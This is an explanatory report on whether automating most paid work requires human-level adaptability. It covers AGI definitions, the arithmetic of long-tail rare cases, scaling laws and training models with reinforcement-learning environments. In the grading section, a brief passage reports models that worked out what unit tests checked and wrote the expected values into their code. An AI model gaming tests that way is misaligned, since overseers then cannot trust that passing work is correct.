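# Does automating most economic work require human-level adaptability?

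## The question and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for an AI system whose abilities are about as broad as a person's, unlike narrow systems that each do one thing, such as playing chess or filtering spam. Researchers and companies define AGI in many ways. Two of the most common definitions are a system that can do paid work and a system that can learn new things as readily as a person does. It isn't obvious that a system needs to learn that readily to do paid work, and many forecasts about jobs depend on whether it does.

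Most people who apply for a loan at a small-town bank have a salary, a credit history and a house in mind, and the loan officer checks whether the repayments fit their income. A system trained on a million old files would probably handle the next ordinary application well. But the next applicants could be a couple who run a travelling sawmill. Their income comes in two lumps a year, their main asset is standing timber, and a cousin overseas owns part of the land under it. Perhaps none of the million files resembles theirs. A decent loan officer can still reach a decision she can defend, by asking what the timber would fetch, calling someone who knows about land titles, and remembering that farmers also live on two lumps a year.

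The system's *coverage* of her job is the share of situations that it handles because its training included close enough examples. *Adaptability* is the ability to perform well in a situation unlike past ones after little new experience. The sawmill is an *edge case*, a situation so rare or odd that the training data contain few or no good examples of it. Other edge cases might be a fisherman halfway through a divorce, or a house with two owners who each claim to be the only one. The job's *long tail* is the many kinds of situation that are each too rare to matter much to a bank, but together make up a noticeable share of all cases.

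Ordinary cases can change too. If the town's main employer is about to close, a steady salary from that employer no longer means what it did in the old files. This is a *distribution shift*, a change that makes the situations a learner meets in use differ from those in its training. How well the learner copes depends partly on its *sample efficiency*, how little data or practice it needs to reach a given level of skill. The officer may learn from one sawmill what a machine would need ten thousand to learn.

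*Continual learning* means that a system keeps and builds on what it learns during use, without losing earlier skills. A system can have some adaptability without this. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes writing essays with a language model whose suggestions were bad for the first four paragraphs or so. Once he rewrote a paragraph and showed the model his version, it started to make good suggestions for the next one. The model had lost all of that improvement by the end of the session.

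The bank doesn't need a machine that can solve the sawmill case if the system can pass the file to a person, which is called *escalation*. Two researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave Patel a similar example, a tax agent that would go through a client's email and receipts, file the return, and ask for approval on the edge cases.

### Three claims that people run together

The best-known definition of AGI in terms of paid work is in OpenAI's charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Our principles*, by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (April 2026), restates the company's mission of making AGI benefit humanity but doesn't repeat the definition.

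Some definitions of AGI are based on learning. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* describes AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans, following the researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills. ARC Prize, which runs tests of this ability, calls the automation of most valuable work a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence, because developers with unlimited training data can "buy" skill. A correct loan decision, for example, looks the same whether the system had seen a thousand similar files or worked the case out afresh. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, sorting definitions by whether they require an AI to do tasks out of the box or to be able to learn them.

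For a long time this difference didn't matter much in practice. The policy researcher Helen Toner points out that if AI had improved smoothly, from something like a schoolchild to something like a graduate, systems might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Instead their abilities are jagged, far above people's at some things and well below at others, so they may meet the definitions years apart. Musser described the resulting confusion in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* in September 2026, after OpenAI said that AGI might have arrived or be imminent with its new model Astra. By some older definitions AGI came several years ago, and by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

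Three separate claims hide in this argument:

1. The definition claim: general intelligence means the ability to replace workers in most paid work.
2. The necessity claim: no system will automate most paid work without human-level adaptability.
3. The sufficiency claim: a system with human-level adaptability would automate most paid work.

In this report, "replace" and "automate" mean *economic substitution*, in which a machine does work, at acceptable quality and cost, that an employer would otherwise pay a person to do.

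Patel (2025) states the necessity claim most plainly, in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He describes a dinner where a biologist said her work involved looking at slides and judging whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a system to do that. Patel objects that nobody gains by building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for that laboratory's next small task. He concludes that a predefined set of skills can't automate even a single job.

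Patel comes close to holding the other two claims as well. He takes AGI to mean the ability to fully automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, and he expects that models that really resembled human workers would spread through firms incredibly fast. Toner, more cautiously, includes AI that is as adaptable as humans among the milestones worth naming, because it could lead to massive and irrecoverable job loss. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* takes the opposite view, that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

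A person can consistently believe all three claims, but none of them implies another. Suppose a few thousand specialised systems, each the product of a huge training effort on one occupation, end up doing most paid work, and none of them learns anything quickly. Then the necessity claim is false. If a laboratory in that world also owns a machine that learns just as people do but costs more per hour than a person, so that it replaces almost nobody, the sufficiency claim is false too. One can still define general intelligence as the ability to replace workers, in which case the specialised systems together have it and the machine that learns like a person doesn't.

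The necessity and sufficiency claims can each be true without the other. If every job involves so many unusual cases that only an adaptable system could do it reliably, but such systems remain too expensive to use, the necessity claim is true and the sufficiency claim is false. If an adaptable system would learn any job within weeks and take it over, but a large enough training effort could have automated the same jobs without adaptability, the sufficiency claim is true and the necessity claim is false. In either case, someone who thinks intelligence is about learning can consistently reject the definition claim.

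The confusion usually comes from the word AGI, which OpenAI defines by the ability to do most jobs and ARC Prize defines by human-level adaptability. "AGI will be able to do most jobs" is true by definition in OpenAI's sense. In ARC Prize's sense, it is close to the sufficiency claim, that human-level adaptability is enough to do most jobs, and it could easily be wrong. "AGI requires human-level adaptability" is true by definition in ARC Prize's sense, but in OpenAI's sense it is the necessity claim, that doing most jobs requires such adaptability. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which lists human cognitive abilities to test, avoids this confusion by stating that it makes no direct prediction about automation. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, gives the general reason for such caution: a machine can displace a worker because it is cheap and easy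 to scale, even if it doesn't match human thought, and it can match human thought in areas where nobody is hiring.

The necessity claim also specifies "human-level" adaptability, so someone can reject it without believing that rote coverage is enough. The model that improved halfway through Patel's essay had some adaptability. Perhaps an intermediate amount would be enough for most work, if combined with broad training and a person to handle the strangest cases.

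### What "most economic work" could mean

A claim that an AI system can do most economic work could refer to most tasks or most jobs. A *task* is one piece of work, such as checking a payslip. A *job* is a changing bundle of tasks for which one worker is responsible. A system might do nine in ten of a loan officer's tasks, and the bank might still need a loan officer. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, a staff member at the research group Epoch AI gives even odds that by around late 2028 or early 2029 an AI will write a usable article of his kind, given two rounds of comments from colleagues. He adds that this doesn't mean he expects to lose his job by then.

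Forecasts about tasks can differ widely from forecasts about jobs. In older expert surveys that Aguilera Briones cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A machine that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job too, so some of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording of the questions.

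The share of jobs automated also depends on how one counts jobs. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten, responding to a forecast about 90% of knowledge-work jobs, asked whether to count individual positions or types of job. One could also count wages. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, found that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that those jobs accounted for 46% of US wages.

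Those figures also give a rough measure of how much work needs no robot, if we count the jobs a person can do entirely at home. A system that took over every such job would cover less than half of US work, by headcount or by wages, and a smaller share in lower-income countries. So if the unit is whole jobs, "most" work in the United States has to include some that can't be done entirely at home. If the unit is tasks, a purely digital system might get past half, since nurses and builders do paperwork too. Many people who talk about AGI now leave out physical work. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* traces a narrowing from any human task, to anything a person can do at a computer, to the economically valuable part of that. When Astral Codex Ten (2023) reported a forecast that AI would go from 20% to 100% of human jobs, weighted by economic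 value, in about three years, one reader asked about a slow leak in an attic water tank that no plumber had managed to find. Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* sets one milestone for most important remote work at no more than a skilled person's cost and another for most important tasks including robotic manipulation.

The question also leaves open which year's work counts. The AI researcher Julian Togelius (2024), in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, objects that once machines outperform people at some valuable work, that work becomes less valuable and people find other things to do. Hardly anyone a thousand years ago could have imagined a country with few farmers and many financial controllers. A developer can collect examples of today's work, but work that appears after the economy adjusts will have no examples at first, so a system that relies on such examples will be unprepared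 for it. The claim that human-level adaptability is necessary is therefore much easier to defend for future work than for a fixed list of present-day occupations.

Being able to do the work is also different from doing it. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* argues that general-purpose systems need many complementary innovations before they raise productivity across industries, and that these spread only as fast as people and institutions adapt. On that view, a system could be capable of most work for years while doing little of it. Patel thinks this is an excuse. He argues that skilled immigrants fit into firms at once, so if firms are slow to adopt AI, the AI probably lacks something those workers have. Low adoption is therefore hard to use as evidence, because each side can explain it.

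Finally, the worker's replacement may be one system or many. OpenAI's charter uses the plural "systems". *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) warns that very large collections of narrow capabilities can nearly satisfy a definition based on breadth of tasks without having the quality the definition was meant to capture. This may not matter to an employer, but it matters a lot to the claim that human-level adaptability is necessary, since a thousand separate systems can cover a thousand kinds of work even if each can do only one kind.

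### Why forecasters care

A forecaster who thinks that coverage is enough can expect mass automation before anyone has solved the learning problem. Trenton Bricken, one of the two Anthropic researchers who spoke to Patel, took roughly this position in 2025. He said that even if AI progress stalled completely, data on white-collar tasks are easy enough to collect, and valuable enough, that we should expect those tasks to be automated within five years. Patel guessed that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear if progress stalled, because without continual learning the models couldn't serve as actual employees. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would be able to learn on the job as easily and quickly as a human in any white-collar work.

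Others think AI could automate AI research before it becomes as adaptable as people. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* grants that today's algorithms would need a huge amount of data to automate the whole economy, perhaps millions of recorded examples for every job. But it argues that AI could first become superhuman at AI research alone, and then invent a learning algorithm that needs far less data. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who commented on Patel's forecast, likewise thinks that full automation of AI research will probably come before machines match the best human sample efficiency. On this route, training would have to cover only one occupation before AI became adaptable enough to learn the rest. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without the basic learning abilities of a child would discover the algorithm that researchers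 have sought for most of a century.

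## How rare situations add up and how much data they need

The amount of data a system needs to cover a job's long tail of rare situations depends mostly on how quickly frequency falls from one kind of situation to the next rarest. Fairly small differences in that rate can change the amount a thousandfold.

### The power-law model

The kinds of situation in a job can be ranked from most to least common. In a *power law*, the probability of the r-th most common kind is proportional to r^-(1+a), where a is a positive number. Word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow such a law. If a = 1, the tenth kind is a hundredth as common as the first. If a = 0.5, it is about a thirtieth as common, so the rare kinds together make up a larger share of situations. Statisticians call this a heavier tail.

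Suppose a system handles the n most common kinds of situation and fails on all the others. Its failure rate is the combined probability of every kind after the n-th. For large n, that sum is close to the area under the curve r^-(1+a) from n onwards, which is n^-a divided by a. The failure rate therefore falls roughly as n^-a.

Suppose the system must see each kind of situation some fixed number of times to cover it. Among D past cases, the n-th most common kind appears a number of times proportional to D × n^-(1+a). The system covers only the kinds that appear often enough, so the number of kinds it covers grows as D^(1/(1+a)). Covering the n most common kinds leaves a share of cases proportional to n^-a, so the uncovered share falls as D^(-a/(1+a)).

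The table works this out for a system that needs ten examples of each kind.

| | a = 1 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds to cover for 1% failures | 61 | 5,900 |
| Kinds to cover for 0.1% failures | 610 | 590,000 |
| Past cases needed for 1% failures | 61,000 | 12 million |
| Past cases needed for 0.1% failures | 6.1 million | 12 billion |

If a = 1, cutting failures from 1% to 0.1% requires the system to learn 10 times as many kinds of case, which takes 100 times as much data. If a = 0.5, it requires 100 times as many kinds and 1,000 times as much data. These ratios don't depend on how many examples of each kind the system needs. The bank with a million old files would fail on about 0.25% of new cases if a = 1, and about 2.3% if a = 0.5.

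In *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), Hutter got the same exponent from an even simpler learner, a lookup table that stores every case it has seen and fails only on new kinds. He also found that if a job has a fixed number of equally common kinds of case, failures fall exponentially as the data grow. If each kind is rarer than the one before by a constant factor, failures fall as 1/D, so ten times the data leaves about a tenth of the failures. The edge-case argument therefore works only if the tail of rare cases is heavy.

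### The quantization model

Some researchers think language models learn in much this way. These models learn by predicting the next *token* (a word or piece of a word), and their *loss* measures how bad the predictions are. As developers add data or *parameters* (the adjustable numbers inside the network), the loss falls roughly as a power law. Researchers call such patterns *scaling laws*.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a network learns in discrete chunks, or *quanta*, each either learned or not. A quantum might be a fact, or a skill such as continuing a numbered list. If the network learns the most frequently used quanta first, and their frequencies follow a power law, then the excess loss (the part that more learning could remove) falls as n^-a in the number of quanta learned. If each quantum takes up the same number of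 parameters, the excess loss also falls as N^-a in the number of parameters N. The counting argument above again gives D^(-a/(1+a)) for data. Progress looks smooth because it averages over many small jumps.

They first tested this on an artificial problem. A network receives a string of 100 bits and must determine whether the number of ones at three particular positions is odd or even. The task had 500 versions, each with its own three positions, and their frequencies followed a power law with a = 0.4. The networks learned each version rather suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the total loss fell smoothly. The exponents didn't match the theory exactly. As training steps increased, for instance, the loss fell with an exponent of about 0.45, whereas the theory predicted 0.29.

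The evidence from real language models is weaker. On Pythia, a family of open models, Michaud and colleagues measured a parameter exponent of about 0.083, leaving out the largest model because it didn't fit the curve. If the theory is right, the frequencies of the quanta should fall off as rank to the power -1.083. To check this, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped them by whether the model seemed to use the same internal mechanism for them. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about -1.24. The match is encouraging but very rough, because they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, and the method returned about -1.1 on the artificial problem, where the true exponent was -1.4.

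If a job had an exponent as low as 0.083, cutting failures tenfold would require about a trillion times as many kinds of situations. But excess loss on internet text is very different from failures on loan files, and there's no particular reason to expect the same exponent for both.

Michaud and colleagues thought their riskiest assumption was that everything a model learns comes in discrete units, or quanta. On most tokens, performance improved gradually across several model sizes, which fits the theory only if many quanta contribute to a single prediction.

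In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) list three artificial settings in which theorists have proved versions of this picture, but they propose a different explanation. With more data, a model can detect statistical links between tokens that are further apart, and so use more of the preceding text. They predicted that loss falls as the amount of data grows, with exponent γ/(2β), where γ describes how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer and β describes how fast correlations between tokens fade with distance. Their measurements of γ and β gave predicted exponents of 0.185 for a collection of simple children's stories and 0.141 for a set of Wikipedia articles, and results from small models trained on each roughly matched. The tests covered links across only a few tens of tokens, so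 the findings may not carry over to the largest models.

Another rival explanation, from Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, concerns model size. Networks represent many more features than their internal representations have dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. In their toy model, when the overlap is strong, the loss falls in inverse proportion to the network's width across a wide range of feature frequencies. Open language models fit this fairly well, with an exponent of 0.91 compared with the predicted 1, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that the match doesn't establish what causes the scaling throughout the network.

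A power law in a model's loss is poor evidence that the model is learning a long tail of separate, progressively rarer skills, since quite different mechanisms could produce the same curve. There is even less theory for reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) found no complete model of scaling laws for any reinforcement learning setting. None of this affects the arithmetic of the power-law model, which requires only that the job has a long tail of rare situations and that the system learns each kind of situation separately.

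### Rare facts in language models

The most direct evidence that frequency matters comes from trivia questions. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted how many documents in a model's training data mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when about ten documents mentioned both, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did.

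Kandpal and colleagues checked in two ways whether models do worse on questions about obscure things because those questions are harder. People who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had previously had many documents, so the documents probably caused the earlier success.

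These models are old now, but at the time, scaling up looked unlikely to solve the problem. Extending the trend, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that BLOOM would need over a quintillion parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Moderately larger datasets, say five times as large, seemed likely to bring only small gains. Collecting from different sources didn't look promising either, because facts that were rare in one training collection tended to be rare in the others. Across five collections, the counts of relevant documents for each question had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. Rare facts have remained difficult since then. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) uses rarely mentioned facts as a harder test because the leading models increasingly agree on the answers to common questions.

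Looking things up worked much better. When Kandpal and colleagues gave the model three retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs, its accuracy on rare questions was no longer especially low. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) reports a similar gain from retrieving documents from the training data. For written facts, a system may therefore need only one good document, as long as it can find it. This helps the loan officer's replacement with an obscure rule about land titles, but it helps less with deciding whether to lend to the sawmill, because probably no document answers that question.

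There is also a theoretical reason why rare examples matter to a learner. Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) argues that when data have a long tail, a learner may need to memorise some examples, meaning that it gets them right only because they were in the training data. An example that appears once may be the learner's only information about its kind. Many such kinds will come up again, so a learner that discards all of these examples loses noticeable accuracy. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), later experiments on images and text supported the theory, though it's unclear how far it extends to more typical datasets.

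### Estimating the share of unseen kinds

A firm can estimate how often it will meet something new using only its own records, without knowing the exponent. Under the *Good-Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, the chance that the next case is of an unseen kind is about the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of cases seen. If 300 of a bank's 10,000 files are each the only one of their kind, the chance is about 3%.

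This works because a file drawn at random from the cabinet can be treated as the next applicant. Its kind is new to the remaining files only if it was the sole example, as is true of 300 of the 10,000 files. Removing one file makes almost no difference to the rest.

The estimate also gives a rough way to measure the tail. Under the power-law model, the share of unseen kinds falls as D^(-a/(1+a)), as the failures do. If the bank's 3% fell to 1% once it had 90,000 files, that would suggest a = 1, while needing 270,000 files would suggest a = 0.5.

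The 3% is the failure rate of Hutter's lookup table, which needs only one example of each kind. A system that needs ten examples of each kind will fail more often, because it also fails on the kinds it has seen between one and nine times. A small sample can also make coverage look complete when it isn't. *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (2025), which applies such estimates to business records, points out that if a small sample happens to contain no kinds seen exactly once, the formula gives full coverage.

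*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the same count to arbitrary facts, which a model can't infer from other facts. It uses the share of these facts that appear only once in training to derive a rough lower limit on the rate of false answers. A system can stay below that limit by declining to answer. A loan system does roughly the same when it passes the file to a person.

### When the work changes

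The Good-Turing estimate assumes that the next case comes from the same mix as the old ones. Suppose instead that 2% of cases turn into new kinds each month because products, laws and customers change. A system that handles every case on the first day and gets no updates would handle 98% of cases after one month, about 96% (0.98 × 0.98) after two, and about 89% after six.

The obvious remedy is regular retraining. If developers retrain the system every six months and each retraining restores full coverage, it misses about 6% of cases on average. With monthly retraining, the average falls to about 1%. By this estimate, a firm could get most of the benefit of continual learning just by retraining more often.

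But retraining only restores coverage if there are enough examples of the new kinds to train on. Suppose an office handles 1,000 cases a month. Five new kinds of case appear each month, and each kind keeps coming up four times a month after that. A system that needs twenty examples of a kind to learn it will take about five months to collect them. Even if its developers retrain it every night, it will end up missing nearly 10% of cases, because it won't yet have learned the kinds that appeared in the last five months or so. A worker who learns from one example would get only the first case of each kind wrong, which is about five cases a month, or 0.5%.

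So frequent retraining can't fully make up for poor sample efficiency. A firm might get around this by pooling cases from many offices. If a hundred banks meet the same new kinds of case and share their files, the wait for enough examples falls from five months to a day or two. Pooling wouldn't work for Patel's biologist, whose laboratory prepares its slides in its own way.

The worker in the example also relies on new kinds of cases recurring. If each of the twenty cases is unique, neither continual learning nor retraining will reduce the failures, because learning from one case doesn't help with the next. The worker then has to handle each unfamiliar case correctly the first time, using general knowledge and whatever she can find out about it.

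The 2% is an illustration, and the true rate surely varies a lot between jobs.

### If kinds are not learned separately

All the figures so far assume that the system learns each kind of situation separately, so that it learns nothing about the sawmill from a thousand farmers' files. This assumption matters more than any other in the model, and it is too pessimistic about how people or language models learn. Michaud and colleagues themselves suggest that it could make more sense to think of quanta as depending on one another. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) also criticises the quantization model for treating skills as independent contributions and leaving their composition largely unexplored.

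How much transfer helps depends on its form. The simplest form reduces the number of examples the system needs. If experience with farmers lets the system learn from two sawmills instead of twenty, the effect is the same as having ten times the data. With a = 1, this cuts failures by a factor of about three. This helps, but the next tenfold reduction in failures still takes 100 times the data.

Transfer helps much more when the system can combine parts it has learned separately. Suppose loan applications differ in income pattern, collateral and ownership, with twenty possibilities for each. There are 8,000 combinations but only 60 parts. A system that can combine the parts could handle the sawmill after seeing lumpy incomes, standing timber and relatives overseas in three separate files. If every part is reasonably common, the long tail of rare combinations may no longer be a problem.

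Some evidence suggests that language models can combine what they have learned to some extent. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites studies in which models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them, and in which broad training supplied the prerequisites for a narrow skill. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) connects composition with Feldman's theory, and suggests that rare examples a system has memorised can serve as material for new combinations. But a combination can have properties that its parts don't have separately. Timber may be good collateral in general but nearly worthless if the cousin who owns the land can block the felling. A system that has learned only the parts would miss this unless it was adaptable enough to work it out.

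Synthetic data and simulation also change the curve by making rare kinds common in training. With natural data, developers must collect enormous numbers of ordinary cases while waiting for the rare ones to turn up. If they can instead produce ten examples of any kind on demand, the data they need grow in proportion to the number of kinds, and the uncovered share falls as D^-a. Cutting failures from 1% to 0.1% then takes 10 times the data at a = 1 and 100 times at a = 0.5, compared with 100 and 1,000 times for natural data. Cagnetta and colleagues cite earlier work in which careful selection of training data beat power-law scaling in theory and in practice.

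However, someone has to know about a kind of case before they can produce examples of it. A simulator of loan applications contains the situations its designers thought of, plus combinations of them. It will do well on well-known rare events, such as a borrower's death, but badly on events nobody imagined. Its examples also need correct answers, which may have to come from an expert for the hardest cases. Reusing the natural data doesn't avoid the problem either. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which rederives the quantization model's scaling laws, assumes that repeated passes over the same text create no new rare skills.

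### The shape of the tail in real jobs

There is little evidence on actual jobs, and some of the best comes from *process mining*, the study of office software's logs of the steps each case goes through. *Navigating Process Mining* (2024) describes one log with 150,370 cases. These cases followed only 231 distinct sequences of steps, and the most common sequence accounted for 56,482 of them, or about 38%. If we count each sequence as one kind of situation, this job has very few rare kinds, and a system could cover nearly all of the job using existing records.

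But two loan files can go through the same five steps even when one belongs to a salaried teacher and the other to the owners of the sawmill. *Evaluating Predictive Business Process Monitoring Approaches on Small Event Logs* (2021) defines variants relative to a chosen set of attributes, so two cases count as the same only if they match on all of them. An analyst who adds the worker's role or the size of the loan will usually get more variants, and with enough attributes every case is unique. The exponent measured from a log therefore depends heavily on which attributes the analyst chooses.

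For coverage, it is natural to count two cases as the same kind if a system that has learned to handle one can handle the other. The exponent then depends on the system as well as the job. For Hutter's lookup table, nearly every loan file with a new detail is a new kind. An experienced loan officer might sort the same cabinet of files into a few dozen kinds, and might not count the sawmill as a new one.

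## The dispute over training systems skill by skill

An experienced loan officer sees few unfamiliar cases because she has already learned so much. Developers can try to give a model the same advantage by training it on more and more of her job. People disagree about whether this could work for most jobs, or whether it would leave out too much of what workers learn on the job.

### How developers add a skill

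In *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict the next token. Every token provides some feedback, even when the model gave the correct one a probability of only 1%. Pretraining gives the model broad knowledge, but it doesn't reliably produce a system that can fix a bug in a large program or prepare a tax return.

Developers teach those skills in two main ways. They can train the model to imitate experts paid to demonstrate a task. Or they can build an *environment*, a simulated workplace with an automatic grader, and train the model in it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts each task many times, the grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behavior in successful attempts more likely.

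Pan, Wang and colleagues built an environment from 2,438 real programming tasks, described in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*. Each task has a codebase the model can run, a description in ordinary language, and unit tests, which are short programs that check whether the code does what it should. Training on these tasks raised the share of problems their agents solved on two standard benchmarks by up to 19 percentage points. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports raising an open model's score on one of those benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, from 11% to 39%.

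Reinforcement learning only works if the model sometimes succeeds, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. In the 2025 interview *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, Sholto Douglas, who was then working on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, told Patel that older systems often made no progress for a long time before they found a reward. Pretraining already enables language models to solve some of the tasks. Developers can speed up learning by grading each step, which takes a lot of expert time, or they can grade only the result and pay for more computing until enough attempts succeed.

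Once the model does well enough on tasks it hasn't seen, the developers release it with fixed *weights*, another name for its parameters. Users can give it instructions and examples, and some products save notes between sessions, but the weights change only when someone trains the model again.

### Which work can be graded

Programming and mathematics suit this method best because a program either passes or fails its tests, and many maths problems have a known answer. Douglas thought in 2025 that reinforcement learning had conclusively reached expert level only in competitive programming and maths. Essays are much harder to grade because quality is partly a matter of taste. He expected AI to help win a Nobel Prize before it wrote a novel worthy of a Pulitzer, since scientific work includes more steps that someone can check.

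Human ratings are a poor substitute for checking whether an answer is correct. Raters tend to prefer longer answers, for instance. Douglas sometimes copies what he needs from a coding session and closes it because the model's answer was 90% right, and a system that learned from his behaviour could easily misclassify this as a rejection.

Automatic graders have problems too. Douglas described models that worked out what a unit test was checking and wrote the expected values into the program. Tests can also reject correct solutions. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had this flaw.

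A bank could build a good grader for part of the loan officer's job, because software can check within seconds whether the sums are right and the forms are complete. But it takes years to find out whether a loan was good, and the bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. Its records are therefore weakest for grading decisions about whom to lend to, which are the most important part of the job.

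Long tasks raise a related problem. Patel (2025) points out that an agent might have to use a computer for two hours before anyone can tell whether it did the task correctly, so each attempt uses a lot of resources and the agent learns little from it. Douglas partly disagrees, because the final result of long work can be easier to judge than the steps. For example, a single design decision on a website may be hard to grade, but it's easy to see whether the finished site works and people like it.

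Many long tasks also divide into shorter ones. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply to Patel, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that more than 99% of the steps in preparing a tax return are fairly common and not really difficult. Developers can train and test a system on each of those steps separately. This helps a lot with tax returns, but less with work where each step can look reasonable even though the overall plan is bad.

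### The case that training is enough

Bricken forecast that white-collar tasks would be automated within five years even if AI progress stalled. Douglas agreed in the same conversation, saying that the algorithms of 2025 were already sufficient, given enough of the right kinds of data. Bricken said the salaries at stake would make the effort worthwhile even if developers had to "hand spoon" every task to the model.

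Training a model to do part of a single job can be worth the money even if the model learns far less efficiently than a person. Suppose 200,000 people do a job and each earns $60,000 a year, so employers spend $12 billion a year on their wages. If a $600 million training effort lets a model do a tenth of the work, it saves $1.2 billion a year, before the cost of running the model, and pays for itself in six months.

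But suppose Patel's biologist spends $5,000 worth of time each year identifying macrophages on one laboratory's slides. A $50,000 training effort would take ten years to pay off, and the laboratory would probably change its methods before then. Skill-by-skill training is worthwhile only when teaching a skill costs less than the total saved across all its uses.

The disagreement is therefore largely about how much of a job consists of skills that many workers share. Patel accepts that it makes sense to teach a model to use a browser or a terminal once, instead of having every copy learn it. But he thinks people underrate how much of most jobs is specific to one company or situation.

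Douglas and Patel disagree about why robots lag behind coding agents. Douglas thinks the main reason is that the internet is full of code but has no comparable record of how people move. With motion recordings from a reasonable fraction of the population, he says, robotics would be on track too. Patel replies that a person can learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little practice, so robotics needs a better learner. Both are probably right, since a better learner would need less data, and more data would help even without one. The important question for automation is whether better learners or more data will become affordable first.

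Nobody can test Bricken's forecast or Patel's more cautious one directly. Both were about what would happen if AI progress stopped in 2025, and it didn't stop.

### Training on thousands of environments

The most ambitious version of this approach comes from Mechanize, a startup that develops simulated work environments and training data. It says it aims to automate the entire economy, and it would profit if AI companies believed that more environments would achieve this. It plans to simulate even long tasks without clear criteria for success, and work that involves other people and interruptions.

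Its founders are fairly open about the weakness of current methods. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) wrote in *How to fully automate software engineering* that models already beat most engineers on narrow coding tasks, but that engineers had to supervise them closely. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) wrote in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* that models trained by reinforcement learning on narrow tasks generalise poorly, and that their performance drops quickly outside the situations they were trained on.

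Barnett and colleagues think the solution is variety. Before the language model GPT-3, developers usually had to train a model separately for each language task. GPT-3 had learned from so much varied text that it could often pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. They expect a similar result from training on thousands of different environments instead of a few.

They estimate that this would take about 10,000 years of work, measured by how long people would need to do the same tasks. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, trained on roughly 600,000 maths problems. At five minutes each, those would take a person about six years. Using as much computing for reinforcement learning as leading developers use for pretraining would take around a thousand times as much work, or 6,000 years. They round this up to 10,000 because the details are so uncertain.

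To get that many tasks, they propose giving a model a detailed specification of an existing program and asking it to write a program that behaves identically. The original program supplies the correct outputs for checking the model's version. The internet has plenty of software to copy, but good tests still take a lot of engineering, and few real jobs consist of exact copying.

Barnett and colleagues expect broad training to make models adapt quickly to entirely new tasks. If they are right, this approach would still rely on adaptability to automate work, and the claim that such adaptability is necessary could be true even though nobody invented a new learning algorithm. They also doubt that copying software would be the last step towards automating all labour, since a model might get very good at coding and still be bad at management or at planning outside software.

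There is also some doubt about how much further reinforcement learning can go. Patel cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that an improvement comparable to one GPT generation would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning. Ord inferred this from a few published charts, and more varied tasks might do better than more of the same, though people have promised this before. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* sceptically describes the argument that earlier attempts disappointed because the environments were bad, and that good ones would bring a sudden jump.

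### Learning on the job

Patel's June 2025 essay draws on over a hundred hours he spent trying to build tools for his podcast. He asked language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips to publish and help write essays, and rated them five out of ten. He complained less about how well they did at first than about being unable to help them improve. His human editors, by contrast, had noticed many small things about what he and his audience liked, and had become very good.

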